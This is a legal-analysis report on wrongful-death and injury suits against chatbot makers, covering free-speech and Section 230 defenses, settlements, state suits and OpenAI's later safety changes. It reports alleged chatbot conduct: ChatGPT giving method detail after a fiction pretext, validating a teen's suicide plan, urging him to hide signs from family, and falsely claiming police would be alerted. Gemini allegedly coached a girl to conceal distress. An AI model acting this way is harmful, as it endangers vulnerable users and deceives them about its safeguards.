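Character Technologies' main defense in *Garcia* was the First Amendment. It argued that Garcia's suit was like earlier ones blaming films, games and music for a death, which courts had consistently thrown out. It also invoked its users' First Amendment rights. *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains that Garcia wanted a court order changing the chatbots, which would have affected everyone who used them.

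Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining what the two had in common. In her view, speech expresses something, and the company had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 Supreme Court case whether a company that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful has made an expressive choice of its own.

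Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and the company could have returned to the question with a better argument. AEI still objected, in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), that she might eventually decide that the output is not protected.

Her critics had two objections, one of which concerns the developer. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech group, argued that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model to produce the output they want. OpenAI's Model Spec, which includes sample replies to suicidal users, is good evidence for this. But the more a reply expresses OpenAI's choices, the harder it is for the company to describe a terrible reply as something nobody there chose.

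The other objection concerns the listener and applies whether or not anyone meant the chatbot's words. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, answered that generative AI is "purely a process of statistical correlation". That may accurately describe where the words come from, but a law that stopped adults from reading a chatbot's summary of the arguments for assisted dying would still restrict what they could learn.

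The listener's argument seems the better of the two, and Conway didn't really answer it in her order. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but considered only whether the output was expressive enough to be speech. The right is strongest for adults, since the law gives states more room to protect children, so it matters more in *Shamblin* or *Enneking* than it did in *Garcia*. It also matters more to a court order covering all future users than to damages for one family.

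Calling the output speech would not settle these suits, because people can be held liable for words, as with threats, fraud and a doctor's negligent advice. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that some states make it a crime to tell someone to end their life. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports an October 2026 filing in which a widow suing over the Florida State shooting argued that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. The families need a court to accept either that they are suing over conduct or that the Constitution doesn't protect this kind of speech.

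### What courts have done about dangerous information

Publishers have usually won when readers or their families sued over dangerous information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe. A federal appeals court rejected their claims that the book was a defective product and that the publisher should have checked it. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* treats the case as a strong precedent in chatbot companies' favor, because the judges feared that liability would deter people from writing about any practical subject, including beekeeping.

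*Winter* is somewhat less helpful to OpenAI than that suggests. The judges distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They thought a chart was more like a compass, a tool people use without considering the ideas in it, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. ChatGPT resembles the encyclopedia when it explains a historical event. It is more like the compass when it checks a calculation, and assessing one person's photograph seems closer to that use.

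*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) may matter most in San Francisco, because a California appeals court decided it and the state's trial judges must follow such decisions. The parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over songs their son had been playing. The court held that the First Amendment barred the suit because the lyrics did not command anyone to act at once. It also found that the death was not foreseeable enough to create a duty of care.

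The families can distinguish *McCollum* by using an earlier California case that the court discussed. A radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles, and teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road. The station was held liable for the motorist's death. The *McCollum* court explained that the station had urged particular listeners on while they were responding, whereas Osbourne had recorded his songs years before, for anyone to buy. ChatGPT is much more like the radio station in that respect, because it answered Adam message by message after he had told it what he was planning.

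In its motion, OpenAI calls ChatGPT dynamic to avoid product law, but compares it to books, which are static, to get the protection of speech. Video games are a better comparison for the company because players interact with them, and the Supreme Court protected them in 2011 partly for that reason. But a studio usually writes a game's scenes in advance and can review them before release, while no one at OpenAI could have read ChatGPT's replies to Adam before he did.

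In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old died after reading a magazine article about a dangerous sexual practice. The article included repeated warnings. A jury found for his mother, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict because describing something dangerous, even attractively, does not amount to inciting a reader to do it. The ruling is a strong precedent for protecting general information, since the court applied this principle even though the reader was a child and had died, but the publisher did not know that this particular reader existed.

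In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), by contrast, a federal appeals court allowed a suit against a publisher. A contract killer had followed its manual on murder for hire, and the victims' relatives sued. The court reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who helps with a crime merely because the help is in writing. This reasoning favors the families in the chatbot suits, but two differences weaken the comparison. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the court's decision, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI will not concede anything similar. The manual also helped with a crime, and suicide is not a crime in California.

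The closest case on suicide itself is *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman, discussed methods with strangers and encouraged them to die. Prosecutors charged him over the suicides of two adults, a man in England and a woman in Canada, under a state law that made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging but upheld the ban on assisting. It held that words alone can assist if they give a person what they need to carry out the act, so instructions about a method can be assistance. The court sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether Melchert-Dinkel's messages amounted to assistance.

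The Minnesota court also refused to apply the usual exceptions for speech that incites or is part of a crime, because suicide was not a crime. A California judge who agreed with that reasoning would have trouble enforcing section 401(a) against anything other than aiding a suicide.

### How three kinds of reply compare

| Reply | Closest cases | Likely protection | What the family would still need |
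|---|---|---|---|
| A general fact about methods | *Winter*, *Herceg* | Strong | A fault in something other than the answer, such as how the system handled earlier disclosures |
| Instructions fitted to a plan the user has disclosed | *Rice*, *Melchert-Dinkel* on assisting | Weak | Proof of whatever state of mind the court requires |
| Validation of a suicidal plan | *McCollum*, *Melchert-Dinkel* on encouraging | Disputed | Evidence of pressure on one person, beyond the expression of a view |

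Validation may have more legal protection than instructions because, under free-speech law, courts are very wary of punishing opinions, including the opinion that a particular suicide is reasonable. This may surprise many readers of the complaints, who would say that telling a 16-year-old his timing made sense was at least as bad as giving him a technical fact. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically and that a jury shouldn't decide whether Shakespeare was unreasonable to do so.

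Volokh's example is a good argument against a rule banning every sympathetic treatment of suicide, but a weaker one against the allegations in *Shamblin*, where one man talked with ChatGPT for hours on the night he died. The Minnesota court struck down the ban because the statute's wording also covered speech far more innocent than Melchert-Dinkel's. It did not hold that his own encouragement deserved protection.

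Massachusetts's highest court has since gone further. In 2019 it upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to end his life and told him to continue when he became frightened and stopped. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect her. If that is right, sustained pressure on a vulnerable person can be punishable even though a general opinion about suicide is not. But Carter knew what she was urging, and a judge would have to decide whether a company can be liable for similar words from its chatbot when nobody at the company knew of them.

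The same difficulty arises with instructions. Paladin conceded that it meant to help, and Minnesota's law applied only to people who assisted intentionally. A negligence claim doesn't require intent. OpenAI can argue that the Constitution bars damages for speech that was merely careless, and none of these cases clearly settles that question.

General facts are the hardest kind of chatbot answer for a family to sue over, and for adults that is probably as it should be. Kristie Carrier objects that ChatGPT's answers about medicine ignored what Alice had already told it. That is a complaint about design, and a court could accept it without deciding that an adult has no right to the facts.

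One recent ruling suggests that judges can separate instructions from the rest of a conversation. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions for material such as "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons, but refused to hide the rest. The order concerned secrecy and did not address OpenAI's arguments for dismissal, but Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue" in the cases. OpenAI may quote that phrase to argue that the suits are really about speech.

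### Is it someone else's content?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Social media companies have relied on it for decades. Conway did not discuss it in *Garcia*, and Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025 that no company had yet invoked it in the chatbot cases. Joshi evidently expects OpenAI to use this defense, because her complaint already argues against it, according to Rinkerman.

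The defense fits chatbots poorly. Kuhl explained in her social media ruling that a service isn't liable for hosting what others write or for making small edits to it, but can be liable for its own speech. Adam supplied a photograph and a question, but ChatGPT wrote the answer.

The closest ruling on AI-written text, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertising. Investors said they had lost money to scammers who used Meta's AI tool to write and illustrate Facebook advertisements. In March 2026, the judge accepted that the scammers' requests had inspired the text, but held that, on the investors' account, "that language is still the creation of Meta". Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads the decision as limiting Section 230 protection for any new text a model produces, though perhaps not for text it copies word for word. The investors still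 lost because federal securities law overrode their claims.

A chatbot company can still argue that its answers are someone else's content. A language model learned everything it can write from other people's text, and it writes only when a user asks. The statute's definitions also cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganize it, which sounds rather like a chatbot. And courts have protected automated features that respond to users neutrally. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* gives the example of a social network that recommended groups to its members.

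These arguments probably don't work for the replies at issue here. The definition determines which companies can use the defense, but the defense covers only information that somebody else provided. It would be odd to say that the millions of people whose writing was used as training data provided a sentence about Adam's plans. Recommending a group is different because its members write what appears in it. The arguments are much stronger when ChatGPT quotes a web page or lists search results, since those have identifiable authors.

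This could create a strange incentive for companies. A company whose chatbot sent a suicidal user to a website containing method information might have a better Section 230 defense than one whose chatbot cautiously summarized the same page and urged the user to call a crisis line, though few people would think the first chatbot was safer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said little to settle the company's view on Section 230. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Dick Durbin recalled that Altman had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. Altman told Durbin he did not yet know the right answer. Marcus quotes the exchange in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*. Neither remark would stop OpenAI from raising Section 230 as a defense in court.

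Courts have given AI companies little support in cases over false statements by AI. A Munich court ruled that the AI summaries above Google's search results were Google's own content, as Techdirt's *liability* page reports, but it applied German law, so Section 230 did not apply. In July 2026 a US judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI to continue (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026)), but did not find Google liable.

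Even if Section 230 covered some replies, several of the families' claims might avoid it. Kuhl described a case in which Yahoo agreed to take down a posting and then failed to. The woman who sued could rely on that promise because her claim did not treat Yahoo as the posting's publisher. Joshua Enneking's mother could argue the same about the alleged assurance that police would be alerted, though she would have to show that a chatbot's statement about its own features counts as a promise by OpenAI. Kuhl also cited a case in which a website had to answer a claim that it failed to warn a user of a danger it knew about, even though other people's use of the site had created the danger. The families' failure-to-warn claims could avoid Section 230 in the same way.

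The defense has also become less useful for ending a case early. In August 2026 a federal appeals court covering California held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* page criticizes the decision on the ground that early dismissal was the statute's main benefit. OpenAI faces both the Soelberg and Tumbler Ridge suits in federal court in California, and if it lost a Section 230 argument there, it would now probably have to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

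OpenAI would also weaken its speech argument by relying on Section 230. After comparing ChatGPT to an author's book, it would have to argue that other people provided ChatGPT's words. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because users might have a right to receive the words whoever provided them. Lawyers also often argue in the alternative. But the company could lose on both. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* describes a common assumption that if Section 230 doesn't cover something because it is a platform's own content, the First Amendment must protect it as the platform's speech. In August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, cast doubt on that assumption when he refused to block a state law restricting addictive feeds for minors. He thought the feeds mostly reflected users' own interests back to them and expressed no message from the companies.

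Davila's comparison of a feed to a mirror only partly fits ChatGPT, because ChatGPT composes new sentences. But several families allege something similar, that ChatGPT repeated a user's despair back in more polished prose. If a judge accepted that description, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the replies as its own expression, and the families could argue that the mirroring itself was the defect.

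## What have settlements and court orders decided so far?

As far as public coverage shows, no judge or jury had ruled by early December 2026 on whether a chatbot company was liable for a user's suicide. Most court orders so far concern where and when a court will hear a case.

| Cases | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five suits against Character Technologies, its founders and Google | Settlement in principle since January 2026, terms undisclosed |
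| 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco | Lead lawyers in place, no known ruling on the claims |
| Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI | In federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to pause or dismiss it |
| Nine state attorneys general against OpenAI | In nine separate state courts, no known rulings |
| Parents of a 13-year-old against Google over Gemini | Filed in November 2026 |

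### The Character.AI settlements

On 7 January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google agreed to settle five suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings describe a "settlement in principle" and contain no admission of liability. In one case that did not involve a death, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

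The Florida court then dismissed Megan Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

A settlement is a contract between the people who sign it. The judge who closes the case doesn't decide whether the app was defective or caused a death, so other courts have no ruling to follow. Rules of evidence also generally prevent another family from using the settlement to prove that the company was at fault. Because the amounts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the companies paid a lot because they expected to lose or a little to avoid the cost of a trial.

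Families elsewhere can still cite Judge Conway's 2025 order in *Garcia*, but no other court has to follow it.

The settlement also left open whether Google was responsible, a question of interest to any company that supplies a model for someone else's app. The families' lawyers argued that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying technology at Google before leaving in 2021, after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built. Google rehired both men in August 2024 and licensed some of Character.AI's technology, in a deal that Nolan puts at $2.7 billion.

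All five cases concerned children. They say almost nothing about what a company would pay, or concede, over the death of an adult.

### Why the Raines opposed joint handling

On 14 November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven suits against OpenAI asked California's courts to put their cases and *Raine* before one judge. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February. By then, four more suits were ready to be added. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, but Murphy's written order covers 12. He left out *Knowlton* because he had no confirmation that its lawyers had given proper notice.

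Under coordination, unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own suit and must still prove its own losses, but one judge decides the questions the cases share. The petitioners argued that this would spare everyone repeated depositions and searches through terabytes of data. They also warned of inconsistent rulings in an area with "a paucity of appellate authority".

OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, opposed it. The law firm Edelson filed both of their suits.

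The Superior Court of California's published order doesn't include the parties' reasons, but some are easy to guess. The Raines had sued more than two months before the petitioners, and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. Joining a larger group meant waiting for newer cases to catch up and perhaps letting other lawyers take the lead. OpenAI could defend itself once instead of in four counties. It could also hope for a single ruling that ChatGPT is not a product, which would remove the strict liability claims from every case. The petitioners accepted that risk in exchange for shared costs.

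Murphy stayed all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. During the stay, nobody could challenge a complaint or file a motion about discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial. Lawyers who had already requested documents still had to negotiate in good faith over incomplete responses. Murphy canceled the 19 February hearing on OpenAI's own request for a stay because his order had made it unnecessary.

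Only two of the eight cases in the original petition involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, so a ruling that depended on Adam Raine's age would leave most of those cases undecided.

### What the San Francisco judge has done since

On 4 August 2026, six months after Murphy's order, the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The team has four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. In large coordinated cases, lead counsel usually write the shared briefs and question the company's witnesses for all the plaintiffs, while each family's own lawyer handles the facts of its case.

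Schulman told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they did not. The warning was probably serious, since two of the plaintiffs had opposed coordination. MLex reports that Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors, is also a defendant in the coordinated litigation.

Coverage through early December includes no report of a ruling by Schulman on a demurrer, an order requiring OpenAI to produce documents, or a trial date. He may have issued routine orders that went unreported, but a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would almost certainly have made news.

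The social media litigation in Los Angeles roughly suggests how long the rest could take. Judge Kuhl ruled on the companies' demurrer in 2023, and the first jury verdict came more than two years later, in March 2026. If Schulman ruled on a demurrer in early 2027 and his cases moved at a similar pace, the first verdict would come in 2029. Judges in such proceedings often start with a few test trials, whose results help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. The choice of cases could matter a great deal here, because *Raine* involves a 16-year-old and months of technical answers, while *Fox* involves a 48-year-old and delusions.

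The proceeding has also grown from 12 suits to 33, and the newer ones may have less in common with the rest. The original petitioners emphasized that their cases involved the same version of ChatGPT, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. Mathias Habib's conversations took place in 2026, months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024 may do little to help his family's case, but evidence of what OpenAI had learned from the earlier suits could help it a lot.

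### The federal ruling in the Soelberg case

Two suits arose from the deaths of Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. Her estate's case is one of the 12 covered by the San Francisco order. Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court on 29 December 2025.

In March 2026, OpenAI asked Chief Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal suit or pause it until the state case ended. Federal courts must normally hear cases within their jurisdiction, but OpenAI relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which allows them to defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances.

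Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit on 13 April. He agreed that the two suits overlapped, with both estates pleading strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death and survival claims. But he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). GPT-4o might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death but not Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. The failure-to-warn claims could also have different outcomes, because OpenAI might have known of a risk that users would harm themselves but not that they would harm others.

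He rejected OpenAI's complaint that the plaintiffs were shopping for a favorable court and trying to recover twice for the same events, Legal Newsline reports. He also accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law.

Judge Seeborg decided only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one, so the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* could give the wrong impression. He did not decide whether Lyons's claims were legally sound, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused any harm.

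Seeborg's reasoning is still of some use to OpenAI. If two deaths linked to one man's conversations raise different questions about causation and warnings, the deaths of many unrelated users must raise many more, and OpenAI can use that to argue against grouping the San Francisco cases. That argument has limits because Seeborg had to ask, under *Colorado River*, whether the state case would resolve the federal one, while Murphy needed only enough common ground to make joint handling sensible.

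The ruling also means that a federal judge and a state judge may both have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product under California law, and they could disagree.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. The eight states use the same outside lawyers and their complaints share large passages of text, according to Bernard and Hendrix, but each sued in its own state court. California's procedure for coordinating cases does not cover lawsuits in other states, so nine courts could interpret nine sets of consumer laws differently.

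The states say that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Their examples of harm include promoting or assisting with suicide, or failing to discourage it. The states also object to dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, the collection of children's data, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. Iowa has added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

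According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the eight October suits contrast OpenAI's marketing with a design that allegedly endangered children and other vulnerable people. This approach lets a state challenge the design in court without first proving that ChatGPT is a product. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that OpenAI's statements would mislead consumers, so it may never have to prove what caused a particular suicide.

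OpenAI's main constitutional and statutory defenses also look weaker against these claims, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising and Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own statements about its product. OpenAI can argue that its statements about safety were true, or too vague for anyone to rely on. It also publicly conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which should help it against any charge that it hid the problem after that date.

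Recent cases against Meta suggest how much such suits can be worth. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading users, which led to a $375 million penalty, according to Common Dreams. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a proposed $17 billion settlement that would also restrict some features for minors. Penalties in cases like these normally go to the state, so the families of people who died by suicide might receive nothing. But a settlement with OpenAI could change how ChatGPT responds to users in distress well before any San Francisco jury reaches a verdict.

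### A suit over Gemini

Google's January settlement concerned its links to Character.AI. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl, whom they call Emma, sued Google in Santa Clara County over its own chatbot, Gemini. Her lawyers say she came across Gemini in Google Search on a school-issued Chromebook and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026.

They allege that over several months Gemini diagnosed Emma with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress, all without alerting her school or parents. Emma told her mother she had thought about wanting to be dead, but she did not attempt suicide. A Google spokesperson replied that the company has shown hotline information in search for years and has built the same protections into its AI search features.

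Because Emma is alive, the case avoids the hardest causation question in the other suits, which is whether a suicide breaks the link between the company's conduct and the harm. Unlike Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin, she can also testify about how the replies affected her. Her parents will instead have to show what psychological injury she suffered and how much of it Gemini caused.

The parents accuse Google of defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment and infliction of emotional distress. They also accuse it of breaking California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026. Google will presumably dispute that an assistant inside a search engine is a companion chatbot. If the parents win that argument, the law could apply to many general-purpose assistants that were never marketed as companions.

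### Are there any answers from appeals courts?

No appeals court is known to have ruled on the main questions in a chatbot suicide case. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists four with "no settled answers": whether a chatbot is a product, whether Section 230 protects its maker, whether the First Amendment protects its output, and whether courts can apply design-defect law to language models. The article predicts that appeals courts will probably take them up "before the decade is out". Until then, judges have to reason from appellate decisions in other kinds of cases.

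| Question | A nearby appellate decision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | *Winter*, on an encyclopedia | Whether a chatbot's answer is more like a book or a tool |
| Does the First Amendment protect its replies? | *McCollum*, on recorded songs | Replies to one person who has disclosed a plan |
| Does Section 230 apply? | The August 2026 ruling that it is a defense, not an immunity from suit | Whether it covers text that a model writes |
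| Can a careless company be liable for a voluntary suicide? | *Tate*, on threats and accusations | A suicide that the company could foresee |
| Must the company alert anyone? | *Nally*, on church counselors | A commercial product, or one that promised an alert |

Even a clear ruling from Schulman might take years to reach an appeals court. In California, a company that loses a demurrer usually can't appeal until the case is over. It can ask the appeals court to review the ruling early, but that court may decline. A family that lost its strict liability claims but kept its negligence claim would normally have to wait too. Murphy designated the First Appellate District to review the coordinated cases, and a published decision from that court would bind trial judges throughout California. An appeal in the Soelberg case would go to the federal Ninth Circuit, which could ask the California Supreme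 Court to decide a disputed point of state law.

The suits over mass shootings may produce an earlier ruling on ChatGPT. OpenAI has already asked federal judges in Florida and California to dismiss them, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. A federal trial judge's decision would not bind Schulman, and the facts are less favorable to the plaintiffs than those in *Raine* because a third person committed the violence. But if either judge decides whether ChatGPT is a product, lawyers on both sides in San Francisco will cite the decision.

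## What did OpenAI and Character.AI change after they were sued?

OpenAI responded to *Raine* in a public post on 26 August 2025, the day the family filed the suit. The company conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations and listed planned changes. Over the next 14 months, it revised what its models should say about suicide and added features such as alerts to a parent or friend. The new rules for replies apply to every user, at least in principle, but most of the alerts work only if somebody sets them up in advance. Character Technologies made a blunter change and stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters.

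| Date | OpenAI's change | What it affects | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, trained with safe completion | Replies | Everyone using GPT-5 |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | Surroundings | Teenagers with a linked parent |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 update on distress | Replies | Everyone using GPT-5 |
| 18 December 2025 | Under-18 principles in the Model Spec | Replies | Ages 13 to 17 |
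| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Choice of model | Everyone |
| 7 May 2026 | Trusted Contact | Surroundings | Adults who sign up |
| 14 May 2026 | Safety summaries announced | Replies, using earlier chats | Users in rare high-risk cases |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Both | Users judged to be under 18 |

In the August post, OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so content that the company meant to block got through. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds and looking for ways to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

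OpenAI also said in the post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although it might refer threats against other people. Joshua Enneking died that month. His mother's lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him police would be alerted, which would have contradicted the company's policy.

### Safe completion and the rule on methods

Earlier safety training largely taught a model to decide whether to answer a request or refuse it. That works badly when the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, because a user with a believable cover story may get everything. Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, scores the safety of the reply that the model writes. OpenAI's researchers describe a training reward that multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

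reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks about a dangerous subject. With invented numbers, a reply containing full instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out usable detail and suggests where to get help might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors replies like it. The older scheme that Mu and colleagues described added the scores, so enough helpfulness could in principle outweigh a safety failure, which can't happen when a safety score of 0 makes the whole reward 0.

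Safe completion should make a cover story less useful. ChatGPT gave Adam Raine the detail he wanted when he said he was building a character, but under this approach that detail would lower the response's score whatever reason he gave. A nurse with a professional question can still get a general answer.

The method is less suited to some of the other allegations. Kristie Carrier objects to ChatGPT giving ordinary facts about medicine to someone who had said she wanted to die, and a grader who read only those answers might find nothing wrong with them. A reply that validates a suicidal plan may contain no dangerous information, so training would discourage it only if the graders also counted validation as unsafe.

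OpenAI changed its written rule less than its training. In the 27 October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) kept the sentence that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", but now gave the rule "root" authority, so even OpenAI's own instructions for a particular product cannot override it. OpenAI also told the model to respond protectively when the context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life, "even if suicidal or self-injurious intent is not stated explicitly". In one example, a user mentions a serious personal setback and then asks an everyday shopping question, and the approved reply addresses the distress.

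The same version kept the instruction to "never change or quit the conversation", which the Raines blame for much of what happened to their son. It also still marked a reply in which the assistant claims to contact the police as overstepping. OpenAI evidently did not accept that staying in the conversation was the mistake, and its later work tries to make the model behave better during such conversations.

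OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new text is organized around five values, including harm reduction and respect for people's autonomy, and has a new section on using context and memory. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. Neither article describes a change to the self-harm rule.

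OpenAI told reporters that its current models do not yet fully reflect its revised model guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company's plainest recent statement on requests for methods, which makes no exception for adults, is in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It says OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis resources.

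### Adults, teenagers and fiction

On 16 September 2025, Sam Altman explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) how OpenAI would treat adults and teenagers differently. He wrote that ChatGPT should not by default give anyone instructions for suicide, but should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. He gave the company's internal slogan as "Treat our adult users like adults".

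A story can depict a suicide without explaining how to carry one out, so the two instructions are compatible. But novelists often want realism, and Altman did not say how much of it ChatGPT should supply. The Model Spec's separate ban on detailed, actionable steps for harming people has no exception for fiction. An adult novelist, or a suicidal adult who claims to be one, should therefore get help with the scene, the characters and the grief of the people left behind, but not with a working procedure.

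Altman wrote that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, "even in a creative writing setting". If a teenager expressed suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Read literally, the rule against discussing suicide would stop a 15-year-old from getting help with an essay on a novel in which a character dies by suicide. It could also stop teenagers from talking about their own suicidal thoughts, though Altman can hardly have intended that, given his plan for responding to them.

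The principles that OpenAI adopted that December sound more moderate. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says its safeguards guide the model to "take extra care when discussing higher-risk areas", including suicide, self-harm and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. This is different from refusing to discuss those subjects. Under the principles, the model should also put safety ahead of other goals and encourage teenagers to seek support offline. ChatGPT did nearly the opposite when it urged Adam not to leave something out where his family might notice it.

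OpenAI tightened the principles again in August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Replies like the one telling Adam that he was not invisible to ChatGPT would seem to conflict with these rules.

Zane Shamblin was 23 and Alice Carrier 24, so none of these principles would have applied to them, although their families describe the same kind of dependence. The closest equivalent for adults is a training change OpenAI announced in October 2025. It began training its models to encourage people who prefer a chatbot's company to seek out other people, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. This encourages adults more than it restricts them, which is perhaps what treating adults like adults requires.

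### Alerts, age checks and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced its parental controls on 29 September 2025 (Vaishnavi J, 2025, *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*). A parent can link an account with a teenager's, turn off memory, and receive an alert when OpenAI's system detects acute distress. The alert bears most directly on *Raine*, since Adam's parents allege that they received no warning about his flagged messages.

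The controls depend on a linked account, and a teenager who wants privacy has little reason to agree to one. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* points out that teenagers also have little reason to give their real age. OpenAI tries to address this with age prediction, which considers the subjects a user discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed, according to The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026). The system can place someone in the teenage version even if they entered an adult's age at sign-up. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to that version, so some adults have to prove their age to get the ordinary one back.

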